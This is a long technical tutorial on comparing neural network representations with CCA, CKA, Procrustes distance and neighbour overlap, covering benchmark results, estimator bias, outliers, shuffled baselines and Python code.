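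This is good evidence that the large directions recur, and it explains why a measure that emphasises them will often give separately trained networks a high similarity score. The small directions may still be important. A direction's variance depends on the inputs, so a property that few inputs have will produce little variance even if the network relies heavily on it when it occurs. CCA gives such a direction the same weight as any other, including directions that are only noise. CCA's broad invariance also makes the score meaningless once a layer has as many units as there are inputs.

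The choice also depends on what kind of map one would accept between the two networks. Two of the linear methods that Roschmann and colleagues consider for bringing image and text models into a shared space allow different maps. The Procrustes method requires the map to preserve right angles, as a rotation does. CCA requires the resulting directions in the shared space to be uncorrelated and of equal size, so the map can stretch and shrink as much as necessary. The similarity scores differ in the same way. When two layers have the same width and no redundant units, a mean canonical correlation of exactly 1 means that some invertible linear map converts one representation into the other on the chosen inputs. A linear CKA of exactly 1 means that a rotation or reflection with uniform scaling is enough. Scores below 1 can't be interpreted this exactly. As Pair 1 shows, CKA can be 0.9999 even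 when one network lacks half of the other's directions.

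## Choosing a measure by testing it on known differences

The measures can disagree as sharply as they do in Pairs 1 and 2, and we can't tell from the formulas alone which one to trust for a trained network. Researchers have therefore tested the measures on cases where they know, or can reasonably assume, which representations are alike.

### Matching layers across networks

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer of one copy, they found the layer of another copy with the highest similarity score, and counted the match as correct if both layers were in the same position. Random guessing would be correct about one time in ten.

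| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 of the median distance | 99.3%, 99.1%, 80.6% |
| Regression R² | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, mean squared and mean | 15.1%, 9.9% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean squared and mean | 10.6%, 1.4% |

Linear HSIC is CKA without the normalisation, so a layer with large activations tends to get a high score with every other layer. Dividing by the size of the activations accounts for the whole improvement from 22 to 99 percent. Kornblith and colleagues tried a range of thresholds for dropping components in SVCCA, and none helped. Mean CCA did worse than guessing, so its scores were consistently higher for wrong layers. Unequal layer widths may be part of the reason, because adding units to a layer can only raise its canonical correlations with another.

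"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" also reports the test on the 12 encoder sublayers of transformers, which all have the same width. Every measure did better than chance, and mean squared CCA and RBF CKA did slightly better than the rest. The poor results for CCA therefore come from one kind of image network and don't show that it fails on language models.

Layer matching is still in use, for example in *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026), which also compares scores with how much models disagree on tasks involving perturbed inputs. But a measure can pass the layer-matching test even if it depends only on a few large directions in the layer that recur in every copy.

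### Seeds and deleted components

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested for both kinds of error. A measure should have specificity, meaning that it changes little when nothing important has changed, and sensitivity, meaning that it changes a lot when something important has. They compared CKA and PWCCA with an older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which is what remains of the difference between two representations after the best possible rotation or reflection:

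d² = min ‖Y − XQ‖_F² = ‖X‖_F² + ‖Y‖_F² − 2‖YᵀX‖_*

The minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q, and the nuclear norm ‖M‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If the widths differ, one adds columns of zeros to the narrower matrix. Ding and colleagues first centre each representation and scale it to a Frobenius norm of 1, which makes d² = 2 − 2‖YᵀX‖_*. ‖YᵀX‖_* then works as a similarity score from 0 to 1. They store units as rows, and for that layout their printed formula has the transpose on the wrong matrix. The product should have one row and one column per unit. The calculation also gives the best map between the representations, Q = UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY.

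To test specificity, they used pairs of BERT models (Google language models with 12 layers of 768 units) trained from different random seeds. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. By CKA, the two copies of layer 7 were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layers 4 or 10 of its own model. Procrustes distance fell between these two measures, distinguishing a change of seed from a change of depth only when the layers were four or five apart.

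To test sensitivity, they deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and compared the result with the original layer. For each measure, they counted a deletion as detectable once it produced a distance larger than the one between two models trained from different seeds. They also trained a linear probe to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences. On the intact layer, it was 80 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for chance.

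| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA detects the deletion, only about 23 of the 768 components are left and the probe has lost more than half of its advantage over chance. The remaining components all lie within the original layer, so every canonical correlation between them and the full layer is 1, and a CCA score that divides by the smaller width would stay at 1 throughout. CCA detects the deletion only if the score uses the full layer as the reference and counts each missing direction as a correlation of 0.

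### Comparing distance with function

These two tests rest on the intuition that a change of seed is unimportant, which is not always true. Ding and colleagues therefore replaced the intuition with a measured outcome:

1. Collect representations that differ in some known way, such as all 12 layers of ten BERT models with different seeds.
2. Measure something each one can do, such as the accuracy of a probe trained on it.
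3. Take the representation with the highest accuracy as the reference. A poor one may be far from everything, including other poor ones that make different mistakes.
4. For each of the others, record its distance from the reference and its difference in accuracy.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if larger distances always go with larger differences in accuracy.

The table gives Spearman rank correlations for the language models. Inference here means deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

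| What varies | Outcome | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe, matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer | Probe, sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading inference examples | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both training seeds | Accuracy on inference with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
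| Both training seeds | Accuracy on inference with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance ranks first in only one row but never last. Ding and colleagues recommend it for this consistency, although its average of 0.58 is only slightly above CKA's 0.56 and PWCCA's 0.54. On image classifiers, Procrustes and CKA performed about equally, and PWCCA could not be computed because the layers had more units than there were inputs.

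The fourth row covers 100 copies of BERT that differ only in the random seed for fine-tuning, the last stage of training. They did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. Ding and colleagues recorded activations only on ordinary sentences, yet the distances still partly tracked this difference in accuracy. So PWCCA's response to seeds partly reflects real differences in function. No measure was much use in the last two rows.

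### Why Procrustes falls between CCA and CKA

Ding and colleagues point out that when two representations have the same principal components but different singular values, every CCA distance between them is zero, while the squared Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared differences between their singular values. CKA weights directions by variance, so it depends mostly on the largest ones. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes CKA as adding up the squared singular values of YᵀX, and Procrustes as adding up the singular values themselves.

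To show how much the squaring matters, suppose a layer has one direction with a variance of 100 and a hundred other directions with a variance of 1 each. Deleting the hundred small directions removes half the total variance. Procrustes similarity between the full and reduced layers is the square root of the share of variance kept, √(100/200) = 0.71. CKA uses squared variances, so it is √(10,000/10,100) = 0.995. Procrustes similarity is 0.99 for Pair 1, where CKA was 0.9999, and 0.20 for Pair 2, where CKA was 0.02.

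*Contravariance Theory* proves that when CKA is close to 1, the Procrustes error must be small and a ridge regression between the two representations must fit well. In the invented layer, a CKA of 0.995 is not close enough, because many small directions can add up to a large part of a representation. A ridge regression can also fit well when CKA is low, as in Pair 2.

### More measures and more tests

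The largest comparison so far, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), applies six tests to 24 measures, using 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Two of the tests correlate similarity with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three use groups of models trained to differ in how many of their training labels were random, how far they could rely on a planted shortcut, or how much the training data had been altered to make them robust. A good measure gives higher similarity within a group than between groups. In the sixth test, similarity should fall as layers of the same network get further apart.

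No measure was best throughout. The table shows where some of the 24 measures placed in each domain when ordered by median rank.

| Measure | Language | Vision | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Distance correlation | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Jaccard similarity | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| RSA | 5 | 13 | 2 |
| SVCCA | 8 | 22 | 19 |
| PWCCA | 17 | 16 | 22 |

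Distance correlation deserves more attention than it gets. It is linear CKA computed from plain distances between inputs instead of squared ones, which gives the most distant inputs less influence. Jaccard similarity compares the lists of each input's nearest neighbours in the two networks, dividing the number of neighbours in both lists by the number in either list.

A measure can rank well overall and still fail on a particular question. For BERT models trained on film-review sentiment, CKA had a correlation of 0.48 with differences in predictions but −0.06 with differences in accuracy. It was also poor at separating models by how much they relied on the shortcut, scoring 0.38 where 1 is perfect and the best measures reached 0.64. It scored 1.00 at the same task on an image network and a graph network. Rankings also depend on scaling. Procrustes distance came fourth in language and 11th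 in vision without scaling to unit norm, but seventh and sixth with it.

ReSi uses only the last hidden layer of classifiers, whereas people usually steer language models in the middle layers. Its tests based on predictions can also give a measure a low score for detecting a real difference, because models with different representations can behave alike.

Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, evaluated new variants of CKA on ReSi and on Ding and colleagues' tests of unfamiliar data. One variant uses the centred Gram matrix as the basis for a random walk between inputs and takes t steps instead of one. This amounts to raising the matrix to the power t, so with dot products the variant puts even more weight on the largest directions than CKA does. The new variants achieved the best results so far in several settings, so the extra weight may not always be a handicap. Some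 of the variants also combine several layers, which could explain part of the gain.

### Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, a close relative of Jaccard similarity, is now common in comparisons of image and language models. It is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its k nearest in the other, averaged over all inputs. The value of k is usually 10. The score ignores the order of the neighbours and all inputs further away.

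In the film-review example with k = 1, the nearest neighbour of each review in network A is the other review with the same verdict. In the version with the length column multiplied by ten, the nearest neighbour is the other review of the same length. The overlap is therefore 0, although linear CKA is 0.28 and an invertible linear map connects the two networks.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proves that for two unrelated representations of n inputs, the expected overlap between their sets of k nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1). With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, that is about 0.01, however many units the layers have. The score depends heavily on the number of inputs. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared an image model with a language model on captioned pictures. The overlap was 0.135 when they searched for neighbours among 1,024 pictures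 and 0.008 among 15 million, where the ten nearest are much closer matches. Overlap scores are therefore comparable only for the same inputs and the same k.

In Python, with the `centre` function from the earlier code:

```python
def procrustes_similarity(X, Y):
    X, Y = centre(X), centre(Y)
    X, Y = X / np.linalg.norm(X), Y / np.linalg.norm(Y)
    return np.linalg.svd(Y.T @ X, compute_uv=False).sum()

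def nearest(X, k):
    X = X / np.linalg.norm(X, axis=1, keepdims=True)
    S = X @ X.T                      # cosine similarity
    np.fill_diagonal(S, -np.inf)     # an input is not its own neighbour
    return np.argsort(-S, axis=1)[:, :k]

def neighbour_overlap(X, Y, k=10):
    pairs = zip(nearest(X, k), nearest(Y, k))
    return np.mean([len(set(a) & set(b)) / k for a, b in pairs])
```

Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, tested whether such scores can predict which models will combine well. In the first experiment, they joined 72 pairs of image and text models by fitting two linear projections into a shared space for each pair. The outcome was how often the caption closest to a photograph from Flickr30k was the right one. In the second, they averaged the weights of two copies of an image model fine-tuned for different tasks, repeated this for 392 merges,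 and measured how much of the original accuracy each merged model kept. The table gives rank correlations between each similarity score and the outcome.

| Measure | Joining image and text models | Merging fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| RSA | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Linear CKA | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Overlap comes first in both columns, but the size of its lead is uncertain. In another analysis of the same 72 pairs, the paper reports a rank correlation of 0.63 for CKA and 0.87 for overlap. Gröger and colleagues also fitted the projections at whichever layers had the highest neighbour overlap, which may have favoured that measure. CKA was slightly better at identifying the single best pair, which it ranked first and overlap ranked second. In the merging experiment, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between overlap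 and retained accuracy depended heavily on the inputs. It was 0.67 when they computed overlap on handwritten digits and 0.42 when they used images from all eight tasks.

### Matching the measure to the question

All these tests evaluate a measure using accuracy, probes, labels, training conditions or the success of combining models. None of them involves changing an activation in one model and checking whether the corresponding change has the same effect in another.

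*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) fits linear maps between the representations of Pythia models and accepts a map if either its R² on new data or the linear CKA between the two representations exceeds 0.5. This rule should have rejected all 20 null controls, but it accepted 12. Applying a random rotation after the map lowers R² to about −0.96 but leaves CKA unchanged, because CKA compares the two representations without using the map. The paper instead proposes perturbing one model, using the map to apply the corresponding perturbation to the other, and comparing the changes in the two models' outputs.

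The choice of measure therefore depends on the question. Every measure in the table also needs checks for outliers and for too few inputs.

| Question | Suitable measure | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which layer of another network corresponds to this one? | Linear CKA | A few high-variance directions can decide the score |
| Has a layer lost its smaller directions? | Procrustes distance, or PWCCA with the full layer as reference | Both respond more to random seeds than CKA does |
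| How nearly is one representation a rotation of the other? | Procrustes distance | Counts uneven stretching as a difference, even if a linear map could undo it |
| How well can a linear map predict one representation from the other? | Regression R² on new inputs | Differs by direction, and large directions dominate it |
| Do two layers contain the same directions, whatever their size? | Mean CCA | Noise counts as much as signal, and the score is meaningless without more inputs than units |
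| Do two fine-tuned classifiers make different predictions? | Distance correlation for text, Jaccard similarity for images | Correlations are moderate, and the evidence covers only last layers |
| Do two networks place the same inputs close together? | Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap | Depends on k and the number of inputs, and ignores larger-scale structure |
| Will an intervention work in the other model? | None of these; carry it across and measure the effect | Needs a map, a target model to run, and controls |

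## Checking that a score can be trusted

Two matrices of independent random numbers, each with 200 rows and 4,096 columns, have a linear CKA of about 0.95. Moving a single input far enough can bring the CKA of two otherwise identical representations close to zero. Using a different measure avoids some of these errors, but most of the errors need a separate check.

### Too few inputs

CCA needs more inputs than units because it ignores every invertible linear change. Let X and X′ be two n × p matrices with p at least n and linearly independent rows. Adding p − n suitable rows to each gives two invertible square matrices, S and S′. If A = S⁻¹S′, then A is invertible and XA = X′. An invertible linear change therefore converts any such representation into any other, so a measure that ignores these changes has to give every pair the same score, which for CCA is 1. Kornblith and colleagues used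 this result as an argument for CKA. Centring removes one dimension, so CCA gives a score of 1 as soon as each layer has n − 1 independent units, or three units for four film reviews.

The inflation starts well before that point. If X and Y are unrelated noise, Y's p units span p of the n − 1 dimensions available to centred columns, and a random centred column has on average p/(n − 1) of its squared length in those p dimensions. Mean squared CCA, the share of Q_X's variance that Y's units explain, is therefore about p/n for unrelated networks.

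For linear CKA, the problem is the diagonal of the Gram matrix. Suppose every unit is independent noise with variance 1. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of one activation, about p. Each off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two unrelated activations, which averages 0 and has a mean square of p. The squared entries add up to about np² on the diagonal and n²p off it. When we multiply matching entries of two such matrices, the off-diagonal products cancel out because their signs are random, but the diagonal products are all positive and add up to np². So:

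CKA ≈ np² / (np² + n²p) = p / (n + p)

For layers of different widths, the result is √(p₁p₂ / ((n + p₁)(n + p₂))), which is almost the same as the formula in Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers this baseline. The participation ratio measures a layer's effective dimension:

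γ = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. The ratio is p if all the variances are equal and 1 if a single direction has all the variance. For network A in the film-review example, it is (4 + 1)² / (4² + 1²) = 1.47. Repeating the calculation with unequal variances gives a baseline of about γ/(n + γ) for CKA. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, note that γ is usually far smaller than the number of units. A small γ doesn't lower the baseline for CCA, because CCA counts every direction equally.

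The table gives the expected scores for two unrelated layers with 4,096 units each.

| Inputs | Mean squared CCA | Linear CKA, equal variances | Linear CKA, effective dimension 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0005 |

The baseline also differs between models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* points out that wider models can appear more similar to everything else simply because they are wider.

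### The debiased estimator

Since the inflation comes from comparing each input with itself, the remedy is to leave the diagonal out:

1. Compute K = XXᵀ and set its diagonal to zero.
2. From each off-diagonal entry, subtract its row sum and its column sum, both divided by n − 2. Then add the sum of all entries divided by (n − 1)(n − 2). Keep the diagonal at zero.
3. Do the same for L = YYᵀ, and take the cosine similarity between the two results.

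The divisors differ from those in ordinary centring to allow for the missing diagonal. In Python, again with the `centre` function:

```python
def centre_without_diagonal(X):
    K = centre(X) @ centre(X).T
    n = len(K)                       # needs at least 4 inputs
    np.fill_diagonal(K, 0)
    r = K.sum(axis=0)
    K = K - (r[:, None] + r) / (n - 2) + r.sum() / ((n - 1) * (n - 2))
    np.fill_diagonal(K, 0)
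    return K

def debiased_cka(X, Y):
    K, L = centre_without_diagonal(X), centre_without_diagonal(Y)
    return (K * L).sum() / np.sqrt((K * K).sum() * (L * L).sum())
```

The debiased score is close to 0 for unrelated representations and can be slightly negative. Murphy and colleagues compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. The debiased score stayed near 0 over that range, while ordinary CKA should rise from 0.07 to about 0.7 according to the formula above.

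They also compared layers of an image classifier with brain scans of people looking at the same 720 pictures. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct pairing of pictures and scans than for a shuffled one. Debiased CKA was about 0 for the shuffled pairing. For the correct pairing, it was small but positive in the early visual areas. Without the shuffled comparison, the ordinary scores would have looked like strong evidence that the network resembles the brain.

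Recording only some of a layer's units lowers the score even after debiasing, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. If both layers have an effective dimension of γ and we record Q units from each, the score is divided by about 1 + (γ − 1)/Q. If γ is 300 and Q is 200, two perfectly aligned layers would score about 0.40. This is mainly a problem in neuroscience, but it also affects anyone who samples units from a language model to save memory.

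With enough inputs, the ordinary and debiased scores converge. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) reports that 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate linear CKA accurately for a dataset the size of ImageNet, which has over a million.

### Outliers

One extreme input can determine a CKA score. Suppose Y is a copy of X in which a single input has moved a distance c. As c grows, that input's distance from the rest dominates Y's Gram matrix. Davari and colleagues prove that the CKA between X and Y then tends to

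(1 / (n − 1)) × (‖x‖² / average squared length) × √γ

where x is the moved input's original activation. For an input of average length, with n = 10,000 and γ = 100, the limit is 0.001, although the other 9,999 activations are identical in X and Y.

One test used the representations of 10,000 training images in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Moving one image's representation a fairly large distance lowered CKA drastically. Moving a whole class lowered CKA to near 0 at a much shorter distance. The direction of the move kept the class on the same side of every decision boundary, so one linear classifier could still sort both the original and moved representations with more than 90 percent accuracy.

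In another experiment, Davari and colleagues trained a network to produce CKA values of their choosing while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. The original network's accuracy was 85.9 percent. Accuracy was 85.5 percent after they raised the similarity between all pairs of layers, 85.4 percent after they lowered it, and 85.5 percent after they made the grid of layer-by-layer scores look like a Christmas tree. In the network with raised similarity, part of a single class had moved far away from all the other images, so training had produced the outlier effect without being designed to. Ordinary training doesn't target CKA values, and they acknowledge that many applications may never run into these changes. But a CKA value on its own is weak evidence about what a network does, especially if we don't know how it was trained.

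In language models, outliers arise without any manipulation. Cárdenas Piepereit averaged the token vectors for each single word and found cosine similarities of nearly 1 between almost any two words in the same model. An early token had such a large activation that it dominated the average. Other researchers have reported very large activations at fixed positions, including the first token. They have also reported "attention sinks", where later tokens attend heavily to the first tokens, whatever those tokens are. In a model that processes text from left to right, the first token's vector can't depend on the rest of the prompt, so if every prompt begins with the same marker, this large vector is the same every time.

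Centring removes a constant vector only if it has the same weight in every row. When each row is an average over a prompt's T tokens, the first token's vector has weight 1/T, so centring leaves a component that varies with prompt length. A high CKA may then reflect little more than the prompt lengths, which are the same for both models.

Giving each token its own row creates a different problem, because unusually long first-token vectors can dominate the score. Suppose each prompt has 100 tokens, the first token's vector is ten times as long as the others, and the rest of the variation has an effective dimension of 50. The direction that separates first tokens from the rest then accounts for about half the total variance. Two models that have only this separation in common would have a CKA of about 0.98.

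Leaving out the first token fixes both problems. A few units can also have very large values at every position, and centring removes their average but not their variation. A simple check is to recompute the score without the 1 percent of activation vectors with the largest norms, and again without the largest principal component of each layer. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation keeps units with large values from dominating the score, but the score then changes if we rotate the representation.

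Another option is to use only the order of distances. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes the triplet similarity index, the share of input triplets in which the first input is closer to the same one of the other two in both networks. Unrelated representations score about 0.5, regardless of their width or the number of inputs. Altering 2 percent of the inputs affects only 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 percent, of the triplets, so it can't change the score by more than 0.06. The index between network A and the version with its length column multiplied by ten is 0.67, because the stretch reverses one of the three comparisons for each review.

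Nearest-neighbour overlap also ignores how far away an outlier is, but it has no such guarantee. In many dimensions, each activation is usually closer to the centre of the data than to any other activation. If ten altered activations landed at the centre, they could become the ten nearest neighbours of every other activation.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two networks may arrange inputs in a similar way because the inputs were already arranged that way. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two random networks by adding noise to every weight of a trained image classifier. On 20 pictures, CKA between the first layers of the two random networks was 0.99. The trained classifier and a version fine-tuned on similar pictures should have had more in common, but CKA between their first layers was 0.95.

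Their correction subtracts the part of each Gram matrix that the inputs can explain. Let K₀ be the Gram matrix of the raw pixels. A least-squares fit gives the coefficient α, and the adjusted matrix replaces K:

α = Σᵢⱼ K₀ᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ K₀ᵢⱼ²

K_adjusted = K − αK₀

The subtraction can produce negative eigenvalues, which a Gram matrix cannot have, so Cui and colleagues set them to zero before computing CKA. The adjusted scores were 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the related ones.

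With only 20 pictures, the sample-size bias probably accounts for part of the 0.99. Cui and colleagues ran a larger and more convincing test on the CIFAR-10 test images. They compared an ImageNet classifier with each of 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how many pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 did with adjusted CKA. With ordinary CKA, either none or 28 percent did, depending on how they made the random networks. From the fifth block on, both versions failed almost completely, so the correction is mainly useful for early layers.

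For language models, K₀ could be computed from word counts or token embeddings. The adjustment assumes that input similarity has a linear effect on K. It also removes any input structure that both networks have learned to preserve, so the unadjusted score is still worth reporting.

Broad categories can dominate the score in the same way. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that on inputs from many categories, CKA mostly measures whether two models separate the categories, which any competent classifier does. The lowest-capacity models in its comparison were the most similar. Restricting the inputs to dogs of different breeds revealed differences between architectures that the broader set had hidden. The CKA of 0.97 between network A and its copy without the length column also depends on this effect. If we keep only the two favourable reviews, the copy gives them identical activations, which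 leaves no variation to compare. When inputs are labelled, one can remove the differences between category means by subtracting each category's mean from its rows before recomputing the score.

The choice of dataset can also change which models appear most alike. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compares 64 image models on 23 datasets. Pairs of models with very high or very low average similarity scored about the same on every dataset, while those in the middle varied most. Anyone studying an intervention should therefore compute scores on the kind of inputs it has to work on, plus at least one other dataset.

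### Shuffled pairings

A raw score needs a baseline. The simplest one comes from shuffling the rows of Y, so that each input in one network is paired with a random input in the other. This keeps the widths, variances and outliers of both representations and destroys only the correspondence between them. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* turns the shuffled scores into a correction:

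1. Compute the real score s, then 200 scores with different random shuffles.
2. Sort all 201 scores in ascending order and take the 191st as the threshold τ. Unrelated representations exceed it at most 5 percent of the time.
3. Report (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.
4. Report a p-value as well: the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s, plus 1, divided by 201.

If the real score is 0.97 and the threshold is 0.95, the corrected score is 0.4.

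Many studies compute scores for all pairs of layers and report the highest. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be well above their average. The baseline therefore has to include the same search. Each repetition applies a new shuffle, the same one for every layer of one model, and takes the highest score across all pairs. Correcting each pair separately and then taking the maximum still inflates the result.

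The correction assumes that inputs are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. This assumption fails for tokens from the same prompt because they resemble one another. If each token has its own row, one should shuffle whole prompts of equal length and keep the tokens within each prompt in order.

Shuffling the rows can't detect the effect of an outlier that both networks share, or similarity that comes from the inputs. Both effects depend on the correct pairing, so shuffling removes them along with any real similarity.

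### Untrained networks

Networks with random weights show how much similarity the architecture and the inputs produce without any learning. Two studies from 2026 found that untrained language models had higher CKA scores than trained ones.

| Study | Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang, 14 models | Linear CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| | Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 |
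| Cárdenas Piepereit, one pair | CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| | Procrustes | 0.95 | 0.11–0.12 |
| | Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

Usama and Chang conclude that models start out similar because they share an architecture, and that training makes them less similar. Cárdenas Piepereit instead argues that a few very large dimensions in the trained models distort CKA and Procrustes.

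For the single pair, Qwen2-0.5B and the encoder of FLAN-T5-base, the reversed order is almost certainly an artefact. The comparison used 24 pairs of concepts, so at most 48 inputs, while the layers have 896 and 768 units. Unrelated noise of that size would score about 0.95 with the ordinary estimator, so 0.81 is not evidence of similarity. The neighbour overlap of the untrained models is also close to chance for two or three neighbours among 48 inputs. A trained score as low as 0.015 suggests that one or two directions account for nearly all the variance in each model, and that these directions do not match between the models. This supports Cárdenas Piepereit's explanation.

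Estimator bias may also contribute to Usama and Chang's result. They used ordinary linear CKA on 800 problems, which would give noise a score of 0.71 to 0.83 in layers of 2,000 to 4,000 units. If training concentrates the variance in fewer directions, this bias shrinks, so the score could fall without any loss of real similarity.

But bias can't explain the untrained models' neighbour overlap. With five neighbours per problem, chance overlap is 5/799, or about 0.006, at any width, and the untrained models reached 0.592. The problems came from four benchmarks, 200 from each. Even if every model had separated the benchmarks perfectly but shared no other structure, the overlap would have been only about 0.025. The untrained models must share finer structure, probably because of the text itself, since prompts with similar words or lengths can end up close together even in a random network.

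The evidence that training makes models less similar is weaker. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.944 for the middle layers of trained models, which is higher than the untrained average, so the result may depend on the layer. Debiased scores for trained and untrained models at the same depth would help settle this. Until then, a score of 0.6 or even 0.9 between two trained language models is poor evidence of what they have learned, unless the untrained score for the same layers and inputs is much lower.

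### What to report

| Report | Be cautious if |
|---|---|
| Number and source of the inputs, which tokens, and any averaging | The rows include the first token |
| Width and effective dimension of each layer | The number of inputs is less than about 20 times the effective dimension, or 20 times the width for CCA |
| Exact measure and estimator | The ordinary and debiased scores differ noticeably |
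| Scores on separate halves of the inputs (resampling with replacement creates duplicates, which inflate the score) | The halves disagree by as much as the difference of interest |
| Score without the longest activations and without the largest component | Either removal changes the conclusion |
| Scores for shuffled pairings, including any search over layers | The real score is only slightly higher |
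| Score for untrained copies at the same layers | It is close to the trained score, or higher |
| Score within categories, and after adjusting for input similarity | The similarity disappears |
| A second measure of a different kind, such as neighbour overlap, with its chance level | The two measures rank the models differently |

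## Reading the scores: layers, training and convergence between models

A score that passes these checks still needs interpretation. Researchers have used CKA and CCA to compare layers within a network, track changes during training, and measure how similar separately trained models are. The most convincing studies combine the score with other evidence, such as probe results or the effect of deleting a layer.

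### Heat maps of layers

A heat map displays the CKA between every pair of layers as a coloured grid. If both axes show the same network, the diagonal is always 1. If the axes show different networks, a bright diagonal means that layers at the same depth resemble each other most.

Some of the pattern comes from the architecture. A ResNet is an image classifier in which each block adds its output to its input, as in a transformer. Kornblith and colleagues found a checkerboard in the heat map of a ResNet, because activations recorded after an addition resembled one another, while those recorded inside a block did not. The additions also make neighbouring layers similar. If a block's output is uncorrelated with its input and has a tenth of the input's variance in every direction, CKA between the activations before and after the addition is 1/1.1 = 0.91, whatever the block computes. Bright cells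 next to the diagonal are therefore expected in a language model's heat map.

Kornblith and colleagues also used heat maps to find layers that contributed nothing. They took a convolutional network without residual connections and repeated its layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but further increases reduced it. In the network with eight times the depth, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. They then trained a probe on each layer to classify the images. In the shallower networks, accuracy kept rising with depth, but in the deepest one it levelled off less than halfway through. The probes thus confirmed that the later layers identified in the heat map did not make the classes any easier to separate.

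### Block structure

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained ResNets of many widths and depths on small images. In the larger networks, they found a long run of consecutive layers with very similar representations, which appeared as a big bright square in the heat maps. They named this pattern block structure. It appeared in networks that were large relative to their training data, including narrower networks when they were trained on fewer images.

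Storing every activation would have taken too much memory, so they used batches of 256 images. They computed a debiased HSIC for each batch, averaged those values, and then calculated the CKA ratio from the averages. The result converges to the debiased score for the whole dataset, whereas an average of separate CKA scores generally would not.

Inside the square, one principal component accounted for most of the variance in each layer. For two such layers, the variance-weighted formula for CKA reduces to (a₁·b₁)², the squared correlation between their first components. The square nearly vanished when the researchers removed the first component from every layer. They also found signs of redundancy, as probe accuracy hardly improved from layer to layer inside the square, and removing blocks from the middle of the network had little effect on test accuracy.

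Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the dominant component to a small group of images. Most images had small values along it, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one network, the images with large values all had blue backgrounds, while in another that differed only in its random seed, they had white ones. Plain blue images produced even larger activations in the first network, but plain white images did not.

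Leaving out the 10 percent of images with the largest values removed the square in all three training runs examined, and in one run leaving out 1 percent was enough. This is the outlier problem from the previous section, and here it arose in ordinary training. The square shows that many layers pass along a strong response to a few images. We can learn little from it about how those layers process the other images, so the case for redundancy depends on the probes and the deletions.

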